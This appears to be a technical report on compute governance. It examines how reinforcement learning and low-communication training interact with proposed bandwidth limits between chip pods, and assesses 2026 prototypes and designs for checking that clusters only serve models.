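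In the simulator, the limited memory of small groups also caps the model at 250 billion parameters, so the developer has to use the remaining computation to train on far more text than is efficient for that size. Rahman estimates that this reduces the value of the run by another two-thirds. The combined penalty is about twentyfold, though developers often choose to train on some extra text anyway because a smaller model is cheaper to serve.

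These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups, then extended them to models up to 300 times the size and up to 250 times as many groups. The simulator also assumes plenty of fresh training text and runs of up to two years. The estimates for pipelines are especially uncertain, and with eight stages, cautious assumptions about compressed activations alone cut efficiency to 0.56. Rahman maintains that the broad finding of feasibility is robust, but accepts that the exact values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations.

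Sevilla's main reason for doubt does not apply to a company or state with a large serving fleet, because it already has the chips. Distance alone is not much of a barrier for such an owner either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt single sites first.

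The joint formula gives a rough estimate of the penalty for a fleet under an interconnect limit. Sixteen pods of 128 chips would need 1.9 times as much computation as a single cluster. About 100,000 chips in 781 pods would need 4.8 times as much, making them equivalent to a single cluster of 21,000 chips, which is still ten times the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. Halving the size of the pods would raise the computation needed by only 18 per cent, but would also halve the size of the largest model a pod could train without splitting the model across pods.

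## Reinforcement learning on serving hardware

DiLoCo and similar methods change pretraining so that it can run over slow links. Reinforcement learning needs much less change, because generating rollouts is already inference and only the weight updates need a training cluster. Since 2025, several groups have generated rollouts on cheaper chips, in other data centres or on volunteers' computers.

### One cycle

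*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the reinforcement learning cycle that Prime Intellect used for a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters. At each step, a pool of servers generated 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, for a total of 4,096 rollouts. The servers ran vLLM, standard open-source inference software, with an added command for loading new weights. Graders checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran the model's code against tests. In software tasks, the model worked as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results for up to 200 turns.

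The trainer, a separate group of chips, then compared the answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean score of all 16 answers. If four answers score 1 for being correct and the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

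The serving hardware sends scored rollouts to the trainer and receives new weights, which are by far the larger load. For INTELLECT-2, an earlier Prime Intellect model with 32 billion parameters, the weights took up 62 GB. A step's 4,096 rollouts, at 10,000 tokens each and 17 bits per token, would come to about 87 MB, roughly 700 times less. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that sending the weights requires only a point-to-point link, whereas ordinary training requires a network on which many chips exchange data at once.

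### How old the weights can be

In the simplest version, the rollout servers wait for new weights after every update, and the trainer waits for new rollouts. To avoid this idle time, developers let the servers keep generating answers with old weights while the trainer works. The trainer then learns from answers that the current model might not have given.

The trainer reduces the harm by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by the ratio *r* = *p*(trainer) / *p*(rollout). Here *p*(trainer) is the probability that the current model assigns to the token, and *p*(rollout) is the probability assigned by the model that generated the rollout. Senghaas and colleagues ignored tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5, because extreme ratios can destabilise training. They also discarded any rollout whose generation had spanned more than eight versions of the weights.

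One update of delay appears to be safe. Zhong and colleagues found that a model with 32 billion parameters learned almost identically with and without it, and *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a one-step delay as the most common arrangement. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) saw no harm from delays of up to four steps, but they tested only a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Senghaas and colleagues found that training with one algorithm, GSPO, collapsed at a delay of eight steps, so the tolerable delay depends partly on the algorithm. Some developers still prefer fresh rollouts for part of training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning, the first with delayed rollouts and the second without.

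These limits count updates, not hours. A slow link therefore does little damage if each update also takes a long time.

### Splitting the work between chips and sites

INTELLECT-2 tested this over the internet. Volunteers around the world generated the rollouts, and Prime Intellect updated the weights on its own cluster. Sending the weights to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. Enough checked rollouts for the next step arrived 22 to 29 minutes after that, depending on the length of the answers. Each update took about 22 minutes. The run used rollouts at least two steps old, so sending weights, generating rollouts and updating the model overlapped, and the trainer was seldom idle.

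Prime Intellect could not assume that the volunteers had run the right model, so each volunteer's software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results. A trusted machine then recomputed a sample of those results. The check uses prefill, so it can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer.

Other groups split the work between types of chip. Zhong and colleagues generated rollouts on H20s, which are strong at decode but weak in arithmetic, and updated the weights on H800s in another data centre. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used both chips for rollouts and only H800s for updates.

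| System | Parameters | Chips for updates | Chips for rollouts | Connection between the two | Reported speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Central cluster | Volunteers' machines | About 590 Mb/s | About 22 minutes per update |
| StreamRL | 7 billion | H800s | 32 H20s | 80 Gb/s | 1.23 to 1.31 times the output per unit of cost |
| RollArt | 8 to 32 billion | 32 H800s | 64 H800s and 32 H20s | 200 Gb/s | Steps 1.31 to 2.05 times faster |
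| OrchestrRL test | 14 billion | 32 H800s | 40 H800s | Same cluster | Not compared here |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion | 128 H200s | 352 H200s | Same cluster, 400 Gb/s | About 25 minutes per step |

StreamRL's baseline is the same software running only on H800s, each of which costs 2.85 times as much as an H20. Zhong and colleagues put the time to send new weights for a 72-billion-parameter model over their link at under ten seconds. At 16 bits per weight, it would take at least 14 seconds, which is still short compared with a step of several minutes.

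Gao and colleagues compared RollArt with three other ways of organising the work, run on 128 H800s that cost about a fifth more than RollArt's hardware. Much of RollArt's advantage came from better scheduling, so they also tested the choice of chip separately. They kept 32 H800s for updates and tried three sets of rollout chips of roughly equal cost: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and a mixture of 64 H800s and 24 H20s. Steps took 1.12 to 1.37 times as long with only H800s for rollouts as with the mixture, and 1.30 to 1.68 times as long with only H20s.

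The setup with only H20s did worst because many of the tasks were for agents. An agent that takes dozens of turns has to read new material at every turn. This reading, called prefill, depends on arithmetic speed. On one game with many turns, two H800s took as little as 53 per cent as long as six H20s. On mathematics problems with few turns and long answers, the six H20s took 49 to 79 per cent as long as the two H800s. A cap on arithmetic speed therefore hampers reinforcement learning more for agents than for mathematics.

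Gao and colleagues also report a week-long production run at Alibaba that trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 chips. Five chips generated rollouts for every one that updated weights.

### How much of training is inference

Reinforcement learning was recently a minor expense. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used less than 0.2 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) still described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small relative to pretraining. By January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) said that the laboratories were focusing on increasing it and that it was producing major gains in capability.

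The clearest figure for 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied. The article extends this conclusion to frontier laboratories generally, but Cursor's disclosure covers one specialised model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Reinforcement learning could plausibly take half or more of the training computation for some frontier models, but nobody outside the laboratories can give a reliable average.

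The share also depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, because inference uses the arithmetic units less fully. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning. A developer that divided its operations equally between the two would spend two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

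Rollouts usually take most of the hardware in reinforcement learning. They occupied 56 per cent of the chips in the OrchestrRL test, 73 per cent for INTELLECT-3 and 83 per cent in Alibaba's production run. Jaghouar and colleagues say INTELLECT-2's rollouts took 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as its updates, and they expect the ratio to rise as tasks get harder and more attempts fail. Rollouts do not always dominate, however. When Gao and colleagues timed a software-engineering task on 32 H800s, generation took 54 per cent of each step and the update 23 per cent. Most of the remaining time went on setting up the agent's environments.

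Rollouts would look smaller if measured by operations alone, because generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. Generation would need 4.5 times as many operations as the updates only if a developer generated more than 13 tokens for every one it trained on. Developers do discard many rollouts, including those for prompts that the model always or never solves, but Jaghouar and colleagues' ratio may also include unused chip capacity. If reinforcement learning took half of a model's total chip time and rollouts took three-quarters of that half, inference would account for about three-eighths of the total.

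### The problem for hardware limits

An interconnect limit would affect rollouts very little. Senghaas and colleagues ran each of their 44 rollout servers independently and found that output grew in proportion to the number of servers. INTELLECT-3's trainer occupied 128 chips, the same size as the pod that Scher and Thiergart describe. The whole cycle could therefore run in pods with fast internal links, and only sending the weights would require moving much data between pods.

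Researchers who favour interconnect limits acknowledge that the limits may not restrict all training. Scher and Thiergart designed theirs against large pretraining runs, and warn that such limits might not slow training much if most of its computation became inference, such as generating synthetic training data. Rollouts raise the same difficulty. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who built a prototype, write in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026) that the difference in traffic between training and inference holds mainly for pretraining that updates all of a model's weights. They say the limits may not be effective against reinforcement learning, and leave the analysis to future work. An operator could also describe rollout generation as ordinary serving.

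One reply is that new weights still have to reach the serving pods. At 1 megabit per second, the limit in Scher and Thiergart's worked example, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. INTELLECT-2's 62 GB of weights would take nearly six days instead of 14 minutes. But a limit that strict would also stop operators from loading a model they were allowed to serve, so Scher and Thiergart suggest occasionally permitting fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

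With one transfer every two days, reinforcement learning would be slow but possible. If the trainer could make eight updates before its rollouts became too old, it would average four a day. INTELLECT-3 took 1,500 seconds per step, or about 58 steps a day, so a month of its training would take more than a year at the slower rate. A developer might make up some of the lost time by learning from more rollouts in each update, though none of these experiments tested updates so far apart.

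Checking the weights would be a stronger safeguard than rationing the transfers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that weights could first go to a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm they were permitted before they entered the cluster. An operator serving a finished model rarely needs to load a new one, whereas reinforcement learning produces a new version at every step. They also note that LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of the weights, reduces traffic between groups of chips. They leave open whether it could produce dangerous gains under a limit.

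This reply does not help with limits on chip type. A rule that permits H20s does not stop new weights from reaching them. It can only make the chips that perform the updates scarce, and reinforcement learning needs relatively few of those. At Alibaba's ratio, 1,000 strong chips could use 5,000 others for rollouts, although H20s would be slow at tasks with many turns.

The other reply is that reinforcement learning has to start from a strong base model, which only pretraining can supply. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and improved on it only slightly. It scored 78.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with QwQ-32B's 76.6, and 64.9 per cent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 64.8. INTELLECT-3 started from the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, before reinforcement learning, and scored 90.8 per cent on the 2024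 test. Z.ai's own fully trained version of GLM-4.5-Air scored 84.6.

A limit that prevented pretraining would therefore hold back developers that had no good base model and could not obtain one. It would do less to restrain those that already had one when the limit took effect or could download one, as Prime Intellect did. Nobody knows how far reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base. Cursor reportedly increased the amount of reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base for Composer 1.5, and INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when Prime Intellect ended the run.

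## Proposals to limit bandwidth between small groups of chips

Proposals to limit bandwidth between small groups of chips differ mainly in where they put the limit. Some would have manufacturers build it into new chips, while others would put it in the network equipment of existing data centres.

### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

The idea came out of export controls. In October 2023, BIS requested public comments relevant to building controls into chips, in the same rule that dropped its bandwidth threshold (CNAS, *Secure, Governable Chips*, 2024). According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a proposal to keep communication below 1 GB/s outside a pre-authorised pod originated in a BIS request for comment.

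In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The paper describes a "fixed set", a selected group of chips that could exchange data with one another at high speed but would have little bandwidth to any chip outside the group. The paper's subtitle, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions for exempting chips from the 3A090 export controls. The bandwidth limit was therefore partly a way to allow more exports, since a chip that could not join a large training cluster might not need a licence.

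O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe how the chips in a pod could enforce a fixed set. Each pod would rely on a hardware root of trust, a protected component that verifies a chip's identity and software. The chips would check for altered firmware or extra chips in the pod and stop working if they detected either.

This scheme makes repairs awkward. If each chip failed about once a year, as Google DeepMind assumed in its simulation of a very large training run, a 128-chip pod would have a failure roughly every three days. Many failures need only a restart, but a dead chip would leave the pod permanently one chip short unless the pod could accept a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace chips securely as an open question.

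Their looser version, the adjustable cap, does not fix which chips belong to a group. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. It also caps how many chips it may communicate with, and only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change that cap. The chips check the cap periodically and reduce their links if the authority has lowered it. An operator could therefore gain or lose permission for a larger cluster without buying new chips. A variant would cap total bandwidth instead of the number of chips.

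Limiting how many partners each chip has does not by itself limit the size of the cluster. In the standard ring method of averaging gradients, each chip exchanges data with only two neighbours, so a ring of any size could form even under a cap of two. The authority would also have to ensure that approved groups did not overlap.

It is also unclear which part of the cluster should enforce the limits. Cluster-management software has a record of the whole layout, but an operator may be able to tamper with it easily. Network cards and switches can identify only the devices at the other end of their own links. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and issuing decryption keys only for permitted connections. The H100 can already encrypt traffic over PCIe, its link to the server's main processor, but NVLink would probably need additional encryption circuits.

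An operator could defeat the protection on only a few chips and use them to pass averaged gradients between pods. Scher and Thiergart estimate that ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B needs 131 GB/s in each direction for a pod of 128 chips. Three chips with 50 GB/s network cards could carry that.

### A switch at the edge of the pod

Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set by moving the limit from the chip to the network. Special equipment at the edge of each pod would have a physical switch between a slow connection to the outside, perhaps 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), and an ordinary 400 Gb/s connection, which is 400,000 times as fast. The limits for incoming and outgoing data could differ, because a pod generating long answers sends out relatively few tokens per second.

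Operators need the fast position to load models, since Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s but 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s. However, a full set of weight updates is the same size as the model, so pods training in secret could exchange complete updates whenever the rules allowed a fast transfer.

Inspectors would monitor the switch with security cameras and random visits. They would also have to watch the supply of network equipment, in case someone had modified an approved cable to carry more data. Scher and Thiergart warn that a hidden connection of 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to take part in distributed training. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

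The same equipment could also limit the size of the models an operator serves. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on eight H100s at 16 bits, so an operator with four-chip pods could show that it was not serving models of that size efficiently.

### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart used the example of Llama 3.1 405B to work out how low the limit would have to be. They chose pods of 128 H100s because Meta had used groups of that size, each with its own copy of the model, for most of the pretraining.

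At each training step, a pod sends 405 billion gradients at 2 bytes each, or about 810 GB, and receives the same amount. With a step every 6.2 seconds, the pod needs 131 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction. Charles and colleagues assumed 26 seconds per step, which would require 31 GB/s.

To estimate the bandwidth needed for serving, Scher and Thiergart used Meta's figure of about 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 chips. At that rate, a 128-chip pod would read 40,000 tokens per second and, at 17 bits per token, need 85 kilobytes (KB) per second. Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving.

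| Traffic for one 128-chip pod | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Gradients sent at every step | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients with a 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit (1 Mb/s) | 125 KB/s |
| Tokens coming in, when reading prompts | 85 KB/s |
| Tokens going out, when generating answers | 17 KB/s |

The 10,000-fold saving assumes low-communication training, in which pods exchange updates every 100 steps, as in DiLoCo, and compress each update a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart based the compression on a method that had shrunk gradients 117-fold in fine-tuning, and they call multiplying the two savings imprecise. Later results suggest that the assumption was reasonable. Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps at 0.22 bits per parameter, which is about 2,200 times less traffic than sending 16-bit gradients at every step.

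The 1 Mb/s limit is about a hundredth of the bandwidth that low-communication training would need, so Scher and Thiergart expect it to slow training about a hundredfold. A developer could avoid much of this delay by exchanging updates less often. A compressed update of 8.1 GB takes 18 hours to send at 1 Mb/s. If the pods kept training in the meantime, they would lose little time, but their copies of the model would drift apart for about 10,000 steps before being averaged. In DiLoCo's original tests, 1,000 steps between exchanges already did some harm. The effect of 10,000 steps on a frontier model is unknown, so the limit might lower the model's quality instead of slowing its training.

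By the same reasoning, the 1 GB/s figure that Ansari traces to BIS is much too high. Applied to a whole pod, it would allow 76 times the bandwidth that low-communication training needs, and applied to each chip, it would give a 128-chip pod 128 GB/s, almost enough for ordinary training.

Scher and Thiergart also checked whether pipeline parallelism could get around the limit, since activations are much smaller than gradients. In their example, an operator claims to be serving models on 128 pods of 128 chips. It is secretly training a single model 128 times as deep as Llama, with one pipeline stage in each pod. If the model represents each token as 5,000 numbers at 16 bits, the link can carry

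1,000,000 / (5,000 × 16) = 12.5 tokens per second.

Compressing the activations a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250. Meta's training run processed 2.6 million tokens per second, about 2,000 times as many.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the limit, because a model 128 times as deep needs about 128 times as much arithmetic per token. Even without the limit, the same 16,384 chips would train it at only about 20,000 tokens per second and would take 24 years to get through 15 trillion tokens. With compressed activations, the limit makes training about 16 times slower, or 32 times counting the gradients that each pod sends back to the previous stage. For a model of Llama's size, with about one layer in each pod, the limit would make training thousands of times slower even with compressed activations. The slowdown would be smaller for larger models.

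Scher and Thiergart present these numbers as an illustration and say that setting a real limit would require extensive work with AI developers. Ansari, writing in April 2026, found no quantitative analysis of limits that would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Scientific simulations, for example, can also need fast links between many chips. The Llama calculation also covers only text.

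### Whether current serving fits in a pod

The proposed limit leaves little room for faster serving, because it is only about 1.5 times the traffic in the Llama example. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design brief from Lucid Computing, estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion parameters could read about 450,000 tokens per second and generate about 100,000. These figures are rough because Lucid Computing produced them with an AI research tool. At 17 bits per token, the rack would receive about 960 KB/s and send about 210 KB/s, both above the 125 KB/s limit.

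Scher and Thiergart think compression could reduce text to less than one bit per token, which would bring this traffic back under the limit. But requests also carry encryption and formatting. Lucid Computing allows a factor of three for this overhead and prefers a limit of 1 Gb/s, which is a thousand times higher. A regulator could raise the limit somewhat without making it ineffective, since a faster pod also finishes training steps sooner and so needs more bandwidth to train.

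Images need far more bandwidth than text. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack busy with image-heavy requests could take in 30 to 60 MB/s, at least 240 times the limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and monitoring the rest more closely. They also consider letting models receive images but generate only text.

All these figures assume that each copy of the model runs inside one pod. DeepSeek's 320-chip decode unit for V3 would not have fit in a pod of 128 chips, and splitting it between pods would have been too slow. V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, which it sends to eight experts and back in each of its 58 expert layers. At 3 bytes per number for the round trip, this takes about 10 MB of traffic per token, while the token itself takes about 2 bytes. If even a tenth of this traffic had to cross a 1 Mb/s link, one token for one user would take about eight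 seconds.

DeepSeek could instead have used a smaller group, and the extra memory use and delay look modest. At 8 bits per weight, V3 takes up 671 GB, which is 2.1 GB per chip on 320 chips and 5.2 GB on 128. The extra 3.1 GB would use about 4 per cent of each chip's memory and add about 0.9 milliseconds each time the chips fetched the weights. That is about 6 per cent of the 15 milliseconds per token that Zhao and colleagues calculate is spent moving data between experts over 400 Gb/s network cards. The model in Lucid Computing's example also fits in one pod, since the rack has 13.5 TB of high-bandwidth memory and the model needs 6 TB at 8 bits.

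A pod that can serve such a model can also train a smaller one. The same rack can hold DeepSeek-V3's full training state of 10.7 TB. It could repeat V3's pretraining in about four and a half months at 40 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed, the efficiency Lucid Computing assumes, or in about nine months at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved. V3 is no longer a frontier model, but a bandwidth limit between racks would not prevent a developer from training another like it.

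A limit would be more disruptive for operators that send the key-value cache from prefill chips to separate decode chips. Zhao and colleagues report a cache size of 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B. A pod doing only prefill, at 40,000 tokens per second, would send about 21 GB/s to the decode pods. That is about a sixth of the gradient traffic in ordinary training and 1,600 times what low-communication training needs. A limit that allowed this traffic would therefore not prevent training with DiLoCo.

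A more compact cache does not solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3 caches only 70 KB per token, but it also needs about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B, so the same pod could read about eleven times as many tokens per second. It would then produce about 31 GB/s of cached data.

If prefill and decode had to run in the same pod, operators could still divide the pod's chips between the two stages, but they could not shift capacity between pods as demand changed. Prefill chips such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX would have to share a pod with the decode chips.

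Each conversation would also be tied to one pod, because its cache could not move to another. If a user's next message went to a different pod, that pod would have to process the whole conversation from the start. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and reads 1,000 new tokens in each. The model would process 100,000 tokens with a cache, but about 5 million if it had to start again at every turn.

Lucid Computing's design also requires that pods do nothing except answer requests, which Lucid expects to be the heaviest burden on developers. Web searches and code execution would happen outside the pod, and their results would come back as new requests. Ordinary text generation would need little re-engineering, but interactive debugging, fine-tuning and direct database access would be much harder to accommodate.

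### Limits in the chip and limits in the network

Governments could introduce a network limit sooner than governance mechanisms inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart rate the limit's feasibility as high and expect it to take less than two years, since it would need only minor changes to existing technology. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make on-chip mechanisms adequately secure against tampering. Ansari, drawing on the same research, adds another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely on network limits at first.

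Ansari also rates chip-level bandwidth limits as "speculative", the lowest of four readiness grades, meaning they have no clear path to implementation. Limits on cluster size in external infrastructure are rated "near-term" and need engineering but no fundamental research.

CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident before trying to make them tamper-proof. Tampering with such a chip would leave permanent traces. But inspectors would then have to examine the chips, and one of the main reasons to build the limit into the hardware is to avoid inspections.

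Export rules could encourage manufacturers to develop these chips. Under the rules of early 2025, companies in many countries could each import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 in less trusted countries, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features, possibly including fixed sets and restricted bandwidth. Burga advised against relying on these features for exports to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat them. This is also a serious objection to using chip-level limits alone in a treaty between rival powers.

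A limit built into a chip can last as long as the chip does, but if the set of connected chips is fixed, the manufacturer has to choose its size years in advance. A standard server of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which is too little for DeepSeek-V3's weights at 8 bits. Lucid Computing's 6-trillion-parameter example would need at least 75 H100s for its weights alone. A set that seemed large enough when the chips were made could be too small to serve later models, while a much larger one might be big enough for serious training. An adjustable cap avoids this problem, but attackers could try to forge the instruction that raises it.

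Network limits are easier to change or abandon than mechanisms inside chips. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this, because operators could switch equipment and resume large training runs if such runs became safe. But a government that withdrew from the agreement could do the same. They concede that an agreement meant to last for decades would need something more permanent. They doubt that mechanisms inside chips would restrain a state that openly defied the agreement for years either, because it could build its own unregulated chips in that time.

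## Tests and designs of 2026 for checking that clusters only serve

Scher and Thiergart worked out their 1 Mb/s limit on paper. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a trial of a similar limit on real chips, in a project Scher supervised. That year, Amodo Design, which develops and tests hardware for AI verification, also built a limiter, and Lucid Computing designed a data centre around its 1 Gb/s limit.

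### Four chips in two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s. A single 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link connected the servers. A small program on each server counted the bytes and packets the server sent and received, and a central database raised an alert if the traffic passed a threshold.

They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters, each across both servers. The software used fully sharded data parallelism, so the servers exchanged weights in every forward pass and gradients in every backward pass. For comparison, they served a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one server and ran models that generate images and five-second videos.

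| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, either model | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with nothing in between |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Generating videos | Short bursts under 1 MB/s, far apart |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |

Ordinary training therefore needed at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as serving text, and about 3,000 times as much as image generation at its peak. Generating videos caused less traffic than generating images because each clip takes so much computation.

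Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that image and video generation can stay within a limit of 1 MB/s. This is true of their cluster, but the image test handled only one request every two seconds. At that rate, 700 KB/s works out to about 1.4 MB per image. A 128-chip pod producing images at the same rate per chip would send about 45 MB/s at its peak. A more compact image format would reduce this, though probably not enough for a busy pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do recommend setting the limit according to the number of requests and the kind of content a cluster serves.

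### Detecting DiLoCo and stopping it

In the DiLoCo test, each server trained its own copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama for 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the run easily, because each exchange produced a burst at least 15,000 times the rate of text serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set alerts for traffic above 1 MB/s and for more than 2 GB in an hour. A single 16-bit update for this model takes 16 GB, eight times the hourly limit.

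They also suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s, which would slow traffic instead of reporting it. At that speed, the 10 TB from the ordinary run would take at least 116 days to send, compared with about an hour over the unrestricted link. The 100 GB from the DiLoCo run would take only 28 hours. For low-communication training of a small model, the alert was thus a better safeguard than the cap would have been, though an alert is useful only if the verifier can trust the readings.

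The verifier can't rely on this prototype's monitor, because it is software running on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". They see it as a way for companies within one country to build confidence, but a treaty between rivals would need something much more secure. They estimate that engineers could install the monitor in a couple of person-weeks.

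The experiment has other weaknesses as evidence about large data centres. Every model fitted on one or two chips, so no serving group had to spread across servers as DeepSeek's 320-chip unit did. The servers had no NVLink, and the tests left out key-value caching. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and could measure the volume of traffic but not its exact pattern, because a gradient exchange lasts milliseconds. The DiLoCo run used a basic version of the method, without the streaming and heavy compression of later ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know whether a dangerous training run could work with substantially less traffic.

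### Amodo's hardware limiter

Amodo moved the limit out of the server's main software. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, its prototype uses data processing units (DPUs), programmable processors that handle a server's network traffic. They limit the bandwidth of each tray, a removable unit holding a few of a rack's accelerators. DPUs do not handle NVLink, so in a rack where NVLink joins the trays, such limiters would slow traffic leaving the rack without slowing the links that serving depends on.

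A DPU can limit traffic fairly easily, because it only has to count data and hold some of it back. Recording what the data contains is harder. In tests for Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU could compute fingerprints of traffic at only about 162 Gb/s, while its network port can carry 400 Gb/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the limiter a success, but they give no figures for its accuracy and mention no attempt to attack it. Their work is evidence that engineers can build a limiter from existing parts. Such a limiter might not withstand a hostile operator, however, because a DPU is programmable and sits inside the operator's equipment.

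### Lucid Computing's pods and random router

Lucid Computing sizes each pod for the largest model an operator may serve, with enough chips, memory and storage to serve that model efficiently and no more. In Lucid's example of a 72-chip rack serving a 6-trillion-parameter model, each pod has 30.5 TB of fast memory, including both high-bandwidth memory and ordinary server memory.

A device called a traffic shaper limits each pod to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. Requests reach the pods only through a router, which sends each request to a random pod in a group of at least 100. Pods cannot contact each other directly.

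The random router is meant to hinder pipeline parallelism, because it would usually send one stage's activations to a pod that does not hold the next stage.

Lucid estimates that these restrictions would make it at least 350 times as expensive to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the model served. The calculation assumes 8 bytes of training state per parameter, half the usual figure, which favours the developer. Even so, the state takes up 480 TB, which fills the fast memory of 16 pods. The developer therefore can't use DiLoCo with one pod per group and has to split the model into 16 stages.

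Each token then crosses 15 boundaries between stages on the forward pass and 15 on the backward pass. If the model represents a token as 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each, and the developer compresses them fourfold, each crossing takes about 8 KB. That adds up to 246 KB per token. Only one pod in 16 holds the right stage, so each useful delivery takes 16 attempts on average. The number of tokens per second for each pod is therefore

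125,000,000 / (16 × 246,000) ≈ 32.

Without the restrictions, each pod would contribute 12,000 tokens per second, more than 370 times as many. A run that 440 unrestricted pods could finish in three months would take 10,000 restricted pods about four years. Lucid's central estimates of the penalty are higher, from 1,000 to 10,000 times.

This analysis came from the same AI research tool as Lucid's traffic figures. When Lucid published the design, nobody had built it or tested it against attack, though the company was working on a proof of concept. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on some uncertain assumptions.

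One of these is activation compression. Lucid's most pessimistic case allows eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model, which together reduce the penalty to about 140. Pluralis-8B compressed its activations a hundredfold, although it was about 7,000 times smaller than Lucid's hypothetical model and the same compression may not work at that scale. Even so, 350 is not a secure lower bound.

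The penalty also shrinks as the forbidden model gets smaller. For a model twice as large as the one served, with the same width and share of parameters active, Lucid's formula gives a penalty of about 75. Lucid does not claim this protection against training models that fit in one pod, or against fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod.

The random router may be the most expensive part of the design for operators. It would nearly always send the next message in a conversation to a different pod, so the hundred-turn agent described earlier would need about fifty times as much prefill. Lucid counts the repeated text in its traffic estimate, yet describes the changes developers would have to make as modest. It accepts that random routing could slow a heavily loaded system, and suggests letting a busy pod refuse new requests for about ten seconds.

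### Why the proposed limits differ a thousandfold

The three limits rest on different estimates of what a pod needs to serve its users.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the pod | 128 | 72 | 72 |
| Tokens per second | 40,000 | 720,000 | 450,000 |
| Bytes per token | 2.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Allowance for overhead | None | None | Threefold |
| Text traffic | 0.085 MB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 5.4 MB/s |
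| Allowance for images | None | None | Up to 60 MB/s in total |
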